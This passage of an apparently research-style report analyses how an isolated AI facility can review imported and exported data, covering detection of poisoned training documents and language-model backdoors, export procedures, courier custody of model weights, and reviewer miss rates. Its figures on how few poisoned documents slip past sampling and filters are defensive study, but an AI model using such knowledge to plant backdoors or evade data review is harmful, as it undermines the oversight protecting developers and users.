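If 250 of 100 million documents are poisoned, a random sample of 10,000 has about a 2.5 per cent chance of including at least one of them. To raise that chance to 95 per cent, the sample size has to be about 3 divided by the poisoned fraction, which is 1.2 million documents. If each document has 1,000 words, a reviewer reading 250 words a minute would need 80,000 hours, or about 50 years of full-time work.

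| Size of the dataset | Poisoned items | Items read | Chance of at least one hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 250 | 10,000 | 2.5% |
| 100 million | 250 | 100,000 | 22% |
| 100 million | 250 | 1.2 million | 95% |
| 1 billion | 250 | 12 million | 95% |
| 100,000 | 250 | 1,200 | 95% |

If a dataset contains 250 poisoned items, reviewers have to read about 1.2 per cent of it, whatever its size, for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one of them. The amount of reading therefore grows in proportion to the dataset, while the attacker's work stays roughly the same.

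All these figures assume that reviewers recognise every poisoned item they read, which is optimistic. A reader would easily have noticed the gibberish in the documents that Souly and colleagues planted, but a real attacker has good reason to make poisoned data harder to spot. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) describes a category of "clean label" attacks, in which the poisoned data must pass a person's inspection of its labels. If reviewers recognise only half of the poisoned items they read, they have to read twice as many items for the same chance of finding one.

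Finding one poisoned document also leaves the others in the dataset. This is useful as a warning, because staff can then search the whole dataset for similar documents or reject everything from the same source.

An automated filter can make human readers much more likely to find poisoned documents, even if it raises many false alarms. Suppose a filter quarantines all 250 poisoned documents along with 1 per cent of the harmless ones, about a million documents in total. A random sample of 10,000 quarantined documents has a 92 per cent chance of including a poisoned one, compared with 2.5 per cent for a sample of the same size from the full dataset. The chance falls to about 71 per cent if the filter catches only half of the poisoned documents, and to zero if it catches none, because people read only what the filter has quarantined.

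The unread documents can stay in quarantine. Losing 1 per cent of a large training set usually does little harm, so a company can use a sensitive filter for this kind of data. The company would find it harder to be so strict with code, because somebody is probably waiting for the file that the filter stopped.

An imperfect filter also makes the attack harder. In the study, the attack worked with 250 poisoned documents but failed with 100, so a filter that removed 60 per cent of the poisoned documents would have stopped it. An attacker who expects the filter can plant more documents, so filtering gives some protection against a careless attacker and less against a well-resourced one.

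### Imports that people can check

The contractor's 100,000 examples are a much better case for human review. If 250 are poisoned, a random sample of 1,200 has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one. At a minute each, the sample takes 20 hours to read, which is modest compared with the harm from training on bad data. The reviewers should understand the task the model is learning, so that they know what good examples look like. They also need to draw the sample themselves, because the contractor could choose one that leaves out the poisoned examples.

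A short configuration file is easier still to inspect, because the reviewer can read all of it instead of sampling. Suppose a 60-line file lists the machines that may connect to a storage server. The reviewer can compare it with the version already in use, find that four lines have changed, and ask the requester to explain each change. A new address that does not match any machine in the facility would stand out. The reviewer might still misunderstand a setting, but can compare the file with a known correct state, which does not exist for a collection of web pages.

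A signed software update is different, because the reviewer cannot read it at all. An update of several gigabytes consists mostly of machine code. The person's job is to confirm a few facts around it:

- the facility asked for this update, in this version;
- the signature belongs to the expected supplier;
- the hash matches the one that the supplier sent separately;
- the facility still needs the update, and nobody has reported problems with it.

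A computer compares the signatures and hashes with practically no errors, and the remaining questions take a few minutes. These checks protect well against tampering with the update on its way to the facility, but not against an attacker who controls the supplier's signing key or a dishonest employee who adds something harmful before the supplier signs the update. A facility could catch some of these attacks by installing the update on isolated test machines, watching how they behave, and adding its own signature only afterwards.

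Most documents in a training set of 100 million probably have neither a known correct version nor a supplier's signature, so the company has to rely on choosing sources carefully, filtering the data automatically, and testing the finished model. Souly and colleagues recommend more research on filtering data before training and on detecting backdoors afterwards. They also found that further training on clean data gradually weakened the language-switching backdoor. The rate varied with how they had planted the poison, but they had too few cases to explain why.

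## Reviewing data before it leaves

Staff reviewing exports have to work out what an outsider could learn from a file or do with it, whereas at import they mostly look for data that could do harm inside the facility. Virus scanners are little help with exports, because a leaked secret can be an accurate sentence in a file with no malware.

The US Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which supervises private contractors' classified computers, has published an unusually detailed export procedure. The strictest rules in its assessment manual (DCSA, 2020) apply to "assured file transfers", which move data to a less classified system. The central rule is that two people take part in every such transfer and both names go in the log. The agency's web page, *NISP Authorization Office (NAO)*, still directs contractors to the manual. Neto's 2025 briefing for contractors, *Best Practices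 for Obtaining & Maintaining an Authorized Information System*, repeats the two-person rule and cites the manual's slightly later version 2.2.

### The export procedure

The steps below follow DCSA, with additions from the Australian Signals Directorate, whose import rules the facility already uses, and from Electronic Design's *Air-Gapped Networks (Part 2)* (2023). Ben Warner, who wrote the article, works for a storage company and earlier worked on secure US military networks.

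1. A researcher asks for the export and gives a reason. DCSA wants a documented justification for every transfer to a less classified system.

2. A data transfer agent takes the job. Three people sign the agent's appointment form, DCSA's *Data Transfer Agent (DTA) Authorization Form*: a manager, the agent and a security officer, who certifies that the agent knows the classification rules. The manager also undertakes to order such transfers "only when absolutely necessary". Warner adds that the agent should not be a system administrator or belong to the IT or security staff, because each person may hold only one privileged account.

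3. The agent puts the files in an empty folder, so that nothing else gets copied by accident, and converts them to a permitted format. The form lists five: plain text, HTML, JPEG, BMP and GIF. Spreadsheets and databases become plain text. Executable programs may not leave.

4. Programs scan the files for viruses, confirm that each file is the type it claims to be, and search for forbidden terms and hidden content. The Australian rules require a keyword check of all text leaving secret and top secret systems. On every system, staff must also check manual exports for protective markings, which are labels such as "secret". Anything that fails goes into quarantine.

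5. A subject expert reviews the files in full. This is someone who knows the project and its classification rules, and who takes responsibility for removing everything that must stay inside. In Warner's account, the expert attests that none of the content is classified.

6. An approver authorises the export. For secret and top secret systems, the Australian rules reserve this for a source that the chief information security officer has verified, and the approver must digitally sign the data.

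7. The agent copies the files onto a factory-fresh disc while a second authorised person watches, and write-protects it immediately. Warner describes finalising the disc, which locks the remaining space so that nobody can add to it.

8. The agent lists what is on the disc, compares each file with the original and labels the disc. File names need checking too, since a name can be secret. If anything unintended got onto the disc, DCSA treats it as classified and bars it from further use in exports.

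9. The agent logs the date, the requester, the file names and formats, the classification, the source and destination, the number of copies, and both people involved.

The approver should sign the file after conversion. The Australian rules require staff to validate the signature during a manual export, so the check will fail if anyone swaps the file after approval.

Those rules also allow a verified service to act as the approver instead of a person, so software could approve routine exports. If that software were a language model, the company would be relying on one model to judge another's output.

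A person who writes a secret report is supposed to mark it as secret, but a model's output has no marking unless the system adds one. Neto describes a safer default for storage media: everything written on a classified system counts as classified until an assured file transfer establishes otherwise. An AI facility could apply the same default to each file a model produces.

DCSA also has instructions for when a secret gets out by mistake. Staff must stop processing, avoid deleting or copying the data, isolate the affected systems and report the incident. They must then find every copy, which is much easier if the log records how many were made.

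### Two people and two kinds of approval

DCSA distinguishes dual authorisation from two-person integrity. Under dual authorisation, a security manager unlocks the ability to write to removable media and a transfer agent writes the data, and the two can work from separate rooms. Two-person integrity means both people must be physically present throughout, and DCSA requires it only for transfers to a less classified system.

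Dual authorisation stops one person from exporting a file alone, and having a second person in the room makes it harder to slip an extra file onto the disc. But the second person may never read the file, so a facility that wants a second opinion on the content has to ask for one separately.

ISSE, a cross-domain transfer system developed by the US Air Force, moves files that its filters flag into a reviewer's inbox, and the organisation using it can require one reviewer or two. Its successor still includes human review, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's brochure *X-ARBITOR*. The successor also unpacks embedded files so that it can filter each one.

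A facility could require two reviewers for exports that might do the most harm and one for routine exports. But it should not limit human review to flagged files, for the same reason as at import.

### Making everything in the file visible

DCSA's general rule is to convert a file before reviewing it. Presentations and drawings are an exception, because conversion merges their layers into a single picture and the reviewer can no longer remove the secret parts. The reviewer has to examine these files in the program that created them, checking every slide, its notes, headers and footers, and separating grouped objects until each one is visible. The reviewer converts the file afterwards.

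A chart on a slide might show five bars while its embedded spreadsheet contains thousands of rows, so DCSA tells reviewers to open the spreadsheet as well. The work of reviewing presentations is another reason to refuse them when plain text will do.

An AI company adapting the list of five formats should put prose and code in separate categories, with different reviewers. DCSA counts source code, scripts and macros as plain text because any text editor can open them. A script written by a model would therefore pass the format check as easily as a meeting note, even though it might run as soon as someone outside double-clicks it.

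DCSA's rule for unreadable content carries over much better. Under its procedure for Unix systems, reviewers must assume that any unintelligible data in a text file is classified. They must assume the same about binary databases, compressed archives and executable programs, because judging these usually takes intensive technical analysis. Staff therefore convert databases to text and unpack archives before they leave. For a program, they review the source code and recompile it at the destination.

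The one exception is when a project's classification guide says that the source code is secret but the compiled program is not. The agent can release the program after inspecting it with a hex editor, a tool that displays a file's raw bytes. The inspection might reveal a project name left in the file, but it gives the agent little idea of how the program works. An AI company trying to protect an algorithm should avoid this exception, because a skilled outsider can often reconstruct an algorithm from compiled code.

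### Reading all of it or a sample

US reviewers could once read only part of a large printout. *Trusted Download*, guidance from DCSA's predecessor, DSS, under rules dating from February 2006, set the minimum at 20 per cent. Reviewers still had to read files on disc in full. Under the current manual, they must review all files "and not just random samples". For printouts, its transfer procedures call for a comprehensive review by a subject expert and no longer mention a percentage.

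Checking a random 20 per cent of pages is a poor way to find a single secret. In a 40-page report, that means checking eight pages. If one page contains something that must stay inside, the sample has a 20 per cent chance of including it. If five pages do, the chance of including at least one of them is about 69 per cent.

Sampling works better when a fault affects the whole output. If software has put the wrong label on every page, any sampled page will reveal the error. The 2006 rules also allowed approved sampling to verify the markings on large volumes of output.

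According to the older guidance, the only "SAFE" way to take unclassified information off a classified system was to print the file and have an expert read it. Someone could then scan the pages into the other system. The current manual still says that printing eliminates the vulnerabilities of electronic media. Printing works well for a two-page summary because it leaves behind embedded files, edit history and hidden text. It is less suitable for code, where one misread character can break the program. It also does not remove a secret from the visible text.

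### How research data centres check results

Research data centres hold confidential records, such as tax returns and medical histories. Approved researchers can analyse the records on a secure system but may take out only their results. All of these centres check results before publication, according to *Runners, repeaters, strangers and aliens*, a paper on how they manage these checks.

A result can disclose confidential information without appearing to. Ritchie and Springbett, in *Checking research outputs for confidentiality risks*, give the example of a table of earnings in a small village, which could reveal the highest earner's income. The checker has to consider what a reader could work out from the table.

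Centres have turned much of this thinking into numerical rules. Northern Ireland's Honest Broker Service (HBS), which gives researchers access to health data, requires at least 10 units, such as patients, behind every correlation coefficient (HBS, 2025). It also rejects coefficients of exactly −1, 0 or +1. If two quantities are perfectly correlated, someone who knows the relationship and a person's value for one can calculate the other.

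HBS also requires statistical models to have more than 10 degrees of freedom, roughly the number of observations minus the number of quantities the model estimates. A model with almost as many estimates as observations can come close to reproducing the original records. *The SACRO guide to statistical output checking*, from a publicly funded UK project, gives rules for each class of statistic, so a checker can identify the class and then look up its rules.

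*Quantitative Data*, a guide for output checkers, distinguishes this rules-based approach from a principles-based one, in which checkers judge each result in context. A rule might require every frequency to rest on at least five observations, for example, and checkers would presume that any table meeting it is safe. Producers of official statistics generally use the rules-based approach, while research centres are more likely to use the principles-based one.

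Rules are quick and consistent, but whoever writes them has to foresee what kinds of output people will request. An AI facility could write rules for benchmark scores or counts of hardware failures. Most research results will still need judgement, because counting can't show whether a sentence reveals a training method.

The best public description of the process comes from OpenSAFELY, a platform for analysing patients' health records. According to the Bennett Institute's *Output checking helps to keep private data safe* (2025), researchers first check their own results inside the secure environment. They then fill in a form explaining what each file shows and how they protected confidentiality, and the request goes to two output checkers.

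Every OpenSAFELY user must be an accredited researcher, and the accreditation course covers data security and basic disclosure control, according to the Bennett Institute's *The OpenSAFELY output checking service* (2023). The researcher, who knows the results best, therefore has some training in spotting disclosure risks.

Most checks take under 30 minutes, and the service has completed most requests in under seven days, so much of the time between request and release is probably spent waiting. These figures are encouraging about speed, but they don't measure how often a checker approves something that should have stayed inside. A centre would need seeded tests or a second, independent check of released files to find that out.

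HBS (2026) rejects any output that breaks its rules or is not easily understood, and the researcher has to correct and resubmit it. An AI facility should do the same. Having a model rewrite an unclear output takes almost no effort, so reviewers have little reason to struggle through it.

Unlimited resubmission is risky, however. If a reviewer has an independent 10 per cent chance of missing a particular leak on each attempt, the chance of missing it at least once in five attempts is about 41 per cent. The reviewer should therefore see the rejected versions and the reasons for rejecting them, and submissions that fail repeatedly should go to someone more senior.

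The centres' numerical rules do not work well for trained models. Suppose a neural network with a million parameters is trained on 100,000 patient records. On a simple count, it has ten times as many estimated quantities as observations, so it would fail the degrees-of-freedom rule. A checker also cannot tell how many patients contributed to each parameter.

A model can also retain details of individual records, which nobody would notice by looking at its weights. To assess that risk, the centre would need to try to recover training records from the model, and a model that passed might still reveal something under a better test. The cautious choice is to keep the model inside and release only its accuracy and other summary results.

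Checkers at these centres can concentrate on confidentiality and leave the quality of the statistics to the researcher, but an AI facility also has to check for unsafe output.

### Five kinds of AI output

Ordinary-looking content can carry information that a reader will not see. A facility can reduce this risk by allowing only plain formats, keeping exports small, and having a person restate the content in their own words before it leaves. Restating takes time and can introduce errors, so the requester should check the new version against the original while both are still inside.

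| Output | What a person can judge by reading | What needs a tool | What should never leave by this route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short answer | Whether it answers the request, reveals a secret or gives dangerous instructions | Forbidden terms; how much the same recipient has already received | Text that the reviewer cannot explain |
| 40-page report | The argument, the conclusions and the visible figures | Forbidden terms; embedded files, notes and edit history | The original editable file; appendices of raw data |
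| Code change | Whether a short change does what the requester asked for | Tests; known flaws; passwords and keys; changes to outside libraries | Compiled programs; code that the reviewer cannot follow |
| Log archive | The list of fields and the summary totals | Removing fields; checking every value | Prompts and answers; the compressed archive |
| Weights | Nothing about the content, only the paperwork | Hash, size and encryption | All weights |

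Human review works best on short answers. Suppose a model inside the facility writes 150 words for Dr Chen on how the recipe's efficiency varies with the data mix. An expert who knows the recipe can read every word and compare the answer with Dr Chen's request, so the choice of reviewer matters more here than the time allowed.

The risk from short answers grows as they accumulate. DCSA requires a check that the files on a disc are not more sensitive together than separately. An AI company needs to extend that check across months of discs, so that a competitor cannot collect enough answers to distill the model. The log should therefore record how much each recipient has received on each topic, and reaching a set limit should trigger a new decision.

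An expert might need an hour or more to read a 40-page report carefully and could still lack the knowledge to judge parts of it. A report on a new chip design may need one reviewer who understands chips and another who knows which training methods are secret. It helps to ask first whether the recipient needs the full report, because a two-page summary is often enough and the reviewer can check it much more closely.

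If the full report has to leave, staff can send the text as plain text and the charts as pictures without the data behind them. The reviewer can decide whether the report reveals a secret without establishing that every claim in it is true. But people outside who will act on the report, for example by building a cooling system to its specifications, need to verify its claims independently. The label should state that nobody has done so yet.

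The export reviewer can decide whether the text of a code change may leave. The team that receives the code should test it on a confined machine before deciding whether anyone may run it. Keeping these decisions separate prevents the receiving team from treating an export approval as evidence that the code is safe.

A reviewer reading a 60-line change can spot a new network connection that nobody requested, but a subtle security flaw is much harder to find because it can look like an ordinary programming mistake. Automated tests and scanners catch some of these flaws, and for small, critical components a machine-checked proof may replace part of the reading. The reviewer should send back long blocks of numbers or encoded text inside the code, under the same rule as other unintelligible data. Removing unnecessary comments leaves less text to check.

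A log archive is too long for anyone to read, since a gigabyte of text is more than 150 million words. The archive will probably also arrive compressed, which is reason enough to refuse it under DCSA's rule. It is better for people to approve a short list of fields once and have a program extract only those fields. The monitoring team outside might get the time of each hardware fault, the machine's number and an error code.

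Free-text fields are the main danger, because an error message can quote the prompt that caused it. The program should leave these fields out or replace each message with a code from a fixed list. Staff can test the extraction by entering a distinctive phrase as a prompt, triggering an error, and then searching the extract for the phrase. The facility could also adopt the data centres' minimum-count rule and report failed log-ins by building instead of by person, provided each total covers at least 10 people.

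Weights should not go through content review, since a reviewer learns nothing useful by reading billions of numbers. This includes a file of changes from fine-tuning, even if it is only a few megabytes and would fit under a size limit or bandwidth cap. Only the company's leadership should decide whether to send weights to an ordinary office network.

Legitimate shipments usually go between two protected sites. For transfers between systems of the same classification, DCSA requires a log, two malware scans and a test that the medium is write-protected. It does not require two-person integrity, although the owner of the information may add it. An AI company should require it, because a drive containing a complete model is probably the most valuable object its couriers will carry.

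## Custody, capacity and delay when people carry the media

A courier's drive can hold a complete model, so the facility has to know where each drive is and who is responsible for it, from the day it arrives blank until staff destroy it. Thiergart and colleagues ask only for "appropriate physical safeguards" and leave each company to decide what those are.

### From blank drive to shredder

Suppose a company is moving a one-terabyte model between two Weight Enclaves. Custody begins with the blank drives. A custodian engraves a number on each one, records it beside the manufacturer's serial number, and locks the batch in a safe. After the company's leadership approves the shipment, the custodian issues drive 147 for it, and two people sign for the drive.

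The same two people encrypt the model and write it to the drive. The SL5 draft requires two people to authorise critical operations on weights, and at least one must be a custodian from the highest vetting tier. It suggests enforcing this with split cryptographic secrets, so neither can complete the operation alone.

The encryption key should never travel with the drive. Google supplies a portable air-gapped computer for use in the field and ships the hardware keys for its disk encryption separately. In a stricter version, the sender holds the key until the receiving site reports that the drive has arrived with its seals intact. If the drive disappears on the way, the sender destroys the key so that the data stays unreadable.

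The drive goes into a numbered tamper-evident bag inside a locked case. The sender gives the receiving site the bag's number by another route, since a seal is useful only to someone who knows which number to expect. US federal rules similarly call for classified packages to have two layers that would show tampering, and a locked briefcase can count as the outer one. The recipient can see from the seal that somebody opened the case, but the model depends on encryption for protection if the case never arrives.

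Two couriers stay with the case for the whole journey. At every handover, both sides sign and write down the time and the seal number. If a seal is found broken, investigators only have to look at the period since the last signature. At the destination, two people check the seal, ask for the key, load the model and compare its hash with the sender's.

Drive 147 should not go back into general use. Overwriting a solid-state drive can miss spare areas that the drive manages by itself, so staff should destroy the encryption key and then shred the drive, again with two signatures.

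At the end of each month, someone other than the custodian compares the register with what is physically there. If the custodian issued 40 drives, and the auditor finds 31 destruction records, six drives in the safe and two at the other site, one drive is missing and the facility has an incident. Many solid-state drives record the total amount of data ever written to them, so the auditor can also compare the amount written with the amount approved. If a drive was approved for one terabyte but its counter rose by two, the difference needs an explanation. The register should also include failed drives that technicians remove for replacement.

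Guards at the exit search people and bags, and compare any media they find with the day's list of issued drives. Couriers and executives go through the same search as everyone else.

### Capacity and delay

A courier can move an enormous amount of data and still be far too slow for some work. Suppose each delivery takes four hours, from the start of copying to the moment the receiving system has the data, and carries 100 terabytes. The average rate is:

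100 × 10¹² bytes × 8 bits ÷ 14,400 seconds ≈ 56 gigabits per second

This is more than 50 times the speed of a one-gigabit office connection, but no data arrives for at least four hours.

Copying can use up much of the four-hour delivery time. At 2 gigabytes per second, writing a single 100-terabyte drive takes almost 14 hours. Ten 10-terabyte drives, written in parallel at that speed each, take 83 minutes to write and another 83 to read at the other end. That leaves 73 minutes for sealing, travel, signatures and checks. Sending more couriers raises capacity, but each delivery still takes four hours.

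Work that rarely crosses the boundary can tolerate this delay. The table's figure of four hours per crossing excludes any wait for someone to review the content.

| Work | Crossings | Time spent on crossings |
|---|---|---|
| Delivering a model | 1 | 4 hours |
| Monthly software update | 1 | 4 hours |
| A batch of test questions, with the answers returned together | 2 | 8 hours |
| A conversation with ten questions | 20 | 80 hours |
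| An agent that calls outside tools 200 times, one after another | 400 | 67 days |
| Training across sites, with 100,000 exchanges of updates | 100,000 | 46 years |

Courier delay hardly matters for a model delivery or a monthly update. It is a bigger problem for an urgent security fix, although a machine with no outside connection is also harder to attack before the fix arrives.

Interactive use is impractical by courier, so users have to work inside the boundary. Some agents can also work with resources kept inside it, such as a copy of a software library that the facility imports once a month. This doesn't work for an agent that needs live search results or a supplier's current prices, because the copy would be out of date.

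Training across several sites is the hardest case. The SL5 draft describes a speculative scheme for reinforcement learning that would drastically cut the number of exchanges between sites. Each site would train its own copy of the model for a day and save the accumulated changes to an encrypted drive. Couriers would take the drives to one site, where staff would merge the changes, and then carry the result back.

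A 90-day run needs about 780,000 exchanges if the sites exchange updates every ten seconds, and 90 under the daily scheme. Between daily merges, each copy goes through 8,640 rounds of training without updates from the others, and the copies may drift apart. Reinforcement learning seems better suited to this than ordinary training, because a site can spend much of its computing time having the model attempt tasks. Experiments would need to test whether the merged model learns as well. Thiergart and colleagues also ask for other ideas.

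With four sites, one of which does the merging, couriers make three deliveries to that site and three from it every day. A custody procedure designed for a few shipments a year would have to handle 540 over the three-month run. If the sites wait for the merged model, they lose a third of each day to two four-hour crossings. If one delivery in a hundred fails or arrives late, about one day in 17 is disrupted. Each drive may carry changes as large as the model itself, and a thief who already has the previous day's model needs only that day's merged changes to reconstruct the new one.

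### The Manning case and the orders that followed

One-terabyte memory cards the size of a fingernail have been on sale since 2019, so a person can carry a whole model out in a pocket, and an exit search may miss it. It is safer to let almost no machine inside write to such cards, as the US military learned in 2010.

Chelsea Manning was an Army intelligence analyst in Iraq with a Top Secret clearance and a legitimate account on SIPRNet, the US military's network for information classified up to Secret. She copied hundreds of thousands of files from the network onto discs, carried the discs out of the secure room where she worked, and passed the files to WikiLeaks. Her workstation could write discs, and nobody had to approve what she put on them.

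Later that year, US Cyber Command issued order 10-133 on removable media. The Defense Security Service's *Checklist for NISP contractors connecting to DoD networks* shows what the order meant for private companies on SIPRNet. The service, DCSA's predecessor, told them to:

- stop all transfers from the network until it had approved new procedures;
- switch off the ability to write to any removable medium on every connected computer, test that it was off, and keep a record for each machine;
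- list the people who needed the ability back, and get a letter from their government customer accepting the risk for those named people, with a new letter for every addition;
- log each transfer, including the size of the document, who wanted it, who made the copy, and the name and serial number of the computer.

Companies that wanted to use flash drives also had to scan them with a sanitisation tool from the National Security Agency.

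Inspectors still enforce a later version of the order, 10-133A. STIG Viewer's *Classified Reproduction* (2026) reproduces part of a Pentagon inspection checklist dated 17 June 2026. Under it, inspectors check that writing to removable media is off by default on all SIPRNet machines and that any exception goes through the approved device-control software. They also check that the official responsible for the system has approved everyone who may transfer data, that a security manager keeps the list of names, and that there are approved written procedures. The only exemption is for urgent, short-term operations where fixed facilities don't exist yet or can't be used.

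These rules would have made Manning's method much harder, since an ordinary analyst's workstation could no longer write a disc. They do less to constrain people on the approved list. A site could meet all five points while an authorised person copies far more than anyone requested, because none of them requires comparing the log with what left. An AI facility should therefore add the monthly reconciliation and allow media to be written at only one or two stations, with two people present.

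There is no good public measure of how many leaks the orders prevented. Secrets have continued to leave by other routes. In 2017 Reality Winner, a contractor, took a classified report out of a National Security Agency site on paper. Paper is less of a risk for model weights than for research secrets, which may fit on one page. Printing even a 100-gigabyte copy of the weights at 3,000 characters a page would take more than 30 million pages.

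### Vetting the people who carry

Thiergart and colleagues sort all positions into five sensitivity levels, SenL-1 to SenL-5, according to access to the protected models and to critical infrastructure. SenL-1 is ordinary corporate access and SenL-5 is for custodians of the weights. The checks and obligations build up with each level:

| Level | Checks | Obligations |
|---|---|---|
| SenL-1 and SenL-2 | Disclosure form, periodic criminal checks, account audits | Confidentiality agreement, acknowledgement of monitoring |
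| SenL-3 | Closer monitoring | Reporting of foreign contacts, limits on second jobs |
| SenL-4 | Interviews with the person and their references | Notice of travel, acceptance of dual authorisation |
| SenL-5 | Intensive monitoring of work on the most restricted systems | Special rules for custodians, restrictions after leaving the company |

The disclosure form imitates the SF-86, the questionnaire for US clearance applicants. Companies repeat the screening every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest. The interval is only slightly shorter for someone who handles the weights than for an office worker, so the scheme depends heavily on what happens between screenings. The draft calls for a team from security, human resources and legal that can have someone's access suspended when warning signs appear. According to the US catalogue of controls that the draft builds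 on, colleagues can often see trouble, such as persistent resentment or conflict at work, before some kinds of insider crime.

Only SenL-5 staff may enter a Red Zone without an escort, so couriers who load or unload drives there should have that level. A driver who takes a sealed case from one door to another and does not have the key could reasonably have a lower level, provided a custodian rides along.

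A company cannot simply get government clearances for these people. As RAND explains, an applicant needs a US agency as sponsor and official duties that require access to classified information, and guarding a commercial model does not by itself meet those requirements. The company has to vet them with sources that a private employer may lawfully use, and it cannot search intelligence files to find out whether an applicant has met a foreign handler.

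Thiergart and colleagues call their scheme the strongest feasible private approximation of a clearance programme, but they expect companies may need government help through classified contracts, information sharing or new laws. They have also not settled how to screen foreign nationals to an equivalent standard, or how much monitoring privacy law allows in California and Illinois. California's law matters because several leading AI companies are based there.

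Government vetting would help, but Manning had passed it. A clearance investigation looks mostly at a person's past, and people can change their minds about their employer afterwards. I would put more weight on the rule that nobody handles a drive alone.

### How isolated AI installations receive their models

The best-documented delivery of a leading model to a high-security site is the one to Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US nuclear weapons laboratory. In January 2025, the laboratory announced an agreement with OpenAI to install OpenAI's reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer that the laboratory planned to move to a classified network and share with two other weapons laboratories, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia.

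In May 2025, an OpenAI representative and armed guards delivered the weights of the company's o3 model in locked metal briefcases, according to Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* (2026), as quoted in *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*.

The delivery may have come before Venado moved to its air-gapped classified network. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Venado’s Yearlong Voyage Powers Vital AI Science* (2025), first published on 8 May, described that move as under way. Vox dates it to August. On 28 August, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that Venado was running o3 and had changed networks "earlier this year". If Vox has the order right, OpenAI sent guards with briefcases to a machine that was not yet on the classified network, which suggests the company wanted to protect its weights as much as the laboratory wanted to protect its network.

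The case shows that physical delivery of a leading model is practical. It is weak evidence of how good the custody was, because the public account does not cover who held the keys, how staff checked the files, or what happened to the briefcases afterwards. The case also fits the pattern in the table above, since the model was carried in once and the scientists use it from inside. One laboratory official told Vox that demand was overwhelming from the start. A courier service for individual questions could not have met that demand.

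Google instead delivers the whole computer. Its air-gapped appliance weighs about 45 kilograms, and two people can carry it. Google or its delegates install the software before delivery, and Google's staff securely wipe the machine when it comes back. The appliance is too big to hide in a pocket, although someone could still remove a part. Its built-in AI services are limited to reading text from images, transcribing speech and translating. It is approved for sensitive but unclassified information.

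Google makes customers responsible for updating its appliance, but its overview does not explain how the files reach a disconnected machine, so customers need their own import procedure. The appliance also keeps its log of system access on ordinary storage until someone manually synchronises it with a larger installation. An intruder could alter this only copy before then, so a facility that adopts a similar machine should copy the log to write-once media more often than it synchronises.

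### Visitors who carry out notes and memories

Outside evaluators test models for dangerous abilities, and some of their methods need access to the weights. Volkov, Schroeder de Witt and Ladish argue that questions and answers alone are not enough for a good audit, but that handing over a copy of the weights risks a leak. They cite a model from the French company Mistral, which leaked in January 2024 after Mistral had shared it with a few other firms, and Meta's LLaMA, which appeared on the forum 4chan a week after its announcement. They acknowledge that neither copy came from an auditor, so the cases are evidence about the danger of giving copies to outsiders in general.

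One proposal is to bring the evaluators to the model. They would hand in their phones and belongings, work in a shielded and guarded room with full access, and leave without any storage media. A milder option is a locked-down laptop with a screen and keyboard but no USB port, printer or video output. Either way, evaluators could take out only roughly what they can read and remember.

Volkov and colleagues think such rooms offer a lot of security for little money, but they present no cost analysis. They also leave open whether the inconvenience would cut an evaluator's productivity by 20 per cent or by a factor of ten. A tenfold cut would make the rooms impractical for most evaluations, so a company should run a trial before making them compulsory.

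Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) drew on 39 experts, with support from Google, to sort the risks of outside evaluation into seven categories in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*. A secure room without ports or phones helps most with theft of the model, stolen log-in details and access that outlasts the evaluation. It helps much less with an evaluator who remembers a way around the model's safeguards or learns enough to rebuild some of its abilities elsewhere.

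Notes need the same control as drives. The facility can issue numbered pages, count them at the end of the day and keep them inside. Anything the evaluator wants to take away, including the final report, then goes through export review. This gives the company being evaluated a chance to remove criticism by claiming it is secret. Before the visit, the two sides should agree that the reviewer may cut technical details but not conclusions, and name someone outside the company to settle disputes.

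Under the SL5 draft, an escort accompanies any evaluator without SenL-5 clearance at all times and logs everything the evaluator does. The escort protects the weights, but the log shows the company which weaknesses the evaluator is looking for. Security staff should keep the log from the team that built the model until the evaluation is over.

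## How often reviewers miss things, and what a second reviewer adds

No one seems to have published a miss rate for people who review data entering or leaving an isolated AI facility, so designers have to estimate one from other kinds of inspection. The closest studies cover airport screening, medicine, legal work and programming, none of which is quite like reading a model's output.

### Rare targets

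Export reviewers, like airport screeners and radiologists, look for something that is almost never there. In experiments by the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people missed 7 per cent of targets when half of the trials contained one, and 30 per cent when only one trial in a hundred did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Other researchers have since found the same effect with mammograms, skin lesions and road hazards, and trained radiologists and airport screeners are also susceptible. Targets are rarer in real breast screening than in most experiments, at three or four cancers per 1,000 women, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*.

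Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications to see how people's performance changes when targets are rare. Rarity had no reliable effect on people's ability to tell a target from a harmless item, but it made them want much more evidence before reporting one, a shift of about 1.8 standard deviations. Smaller studies tended to report larger effects, which suggests some publication bias, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

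This is fairly good news for a facility, because reviewers' willingness to stop a package is easier to change than their ability to recognise a secret. But reviewers who stop more packages also raise more false alarms. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes several attempts by Wolfe and colleagues to reduce the effect, including having two people search together and forcing people to slow down. The only one that worked was giving searchers short bursts in which targets were common and they learned whether they had been right, but this also increased false alarms.

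Feedback after every item can make matters worse. Caruso and colleagues found a larger effect when people were told each time whether they had been right. Nearly all of that feedback confirms that an item was harmless, so people learn not to expect a target. A facility should therefore avoid telling reviewers they were right after each routine approval.

Attention also drifts. In the 1940s the British psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer for occasional double jumps, and they began to miss more of them within about half an hour. Those signals lasted only a moment, whereas a document stays on the screen until the reviewer has finished. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tested 60 people on searches in which either 10 or 50 per cent of trials contained a target. They attribute most misses of rare targets to mind wandering (*Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to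 mind wandering*). That fits the pooled results if a distracted person tends to answer "nothing here" by default.

These studies all involve spotting a shape or an object, while an export reviewer has to understand sentences. Reviewers also open attachments, scroll and run tests, and rarity may have a different effect when people have to handle what they are searching. Dewis, Metcalf and colleagues (2026), in *No stone unturned*, found that rarity affected such hands-on searches differently from purely visual ones. The 30 per cent figure is therefore a reason to expect reviewers to miss rare problems, but it is a poor guide to how often any particular reviewer will miss them.

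### Covert tests at airports

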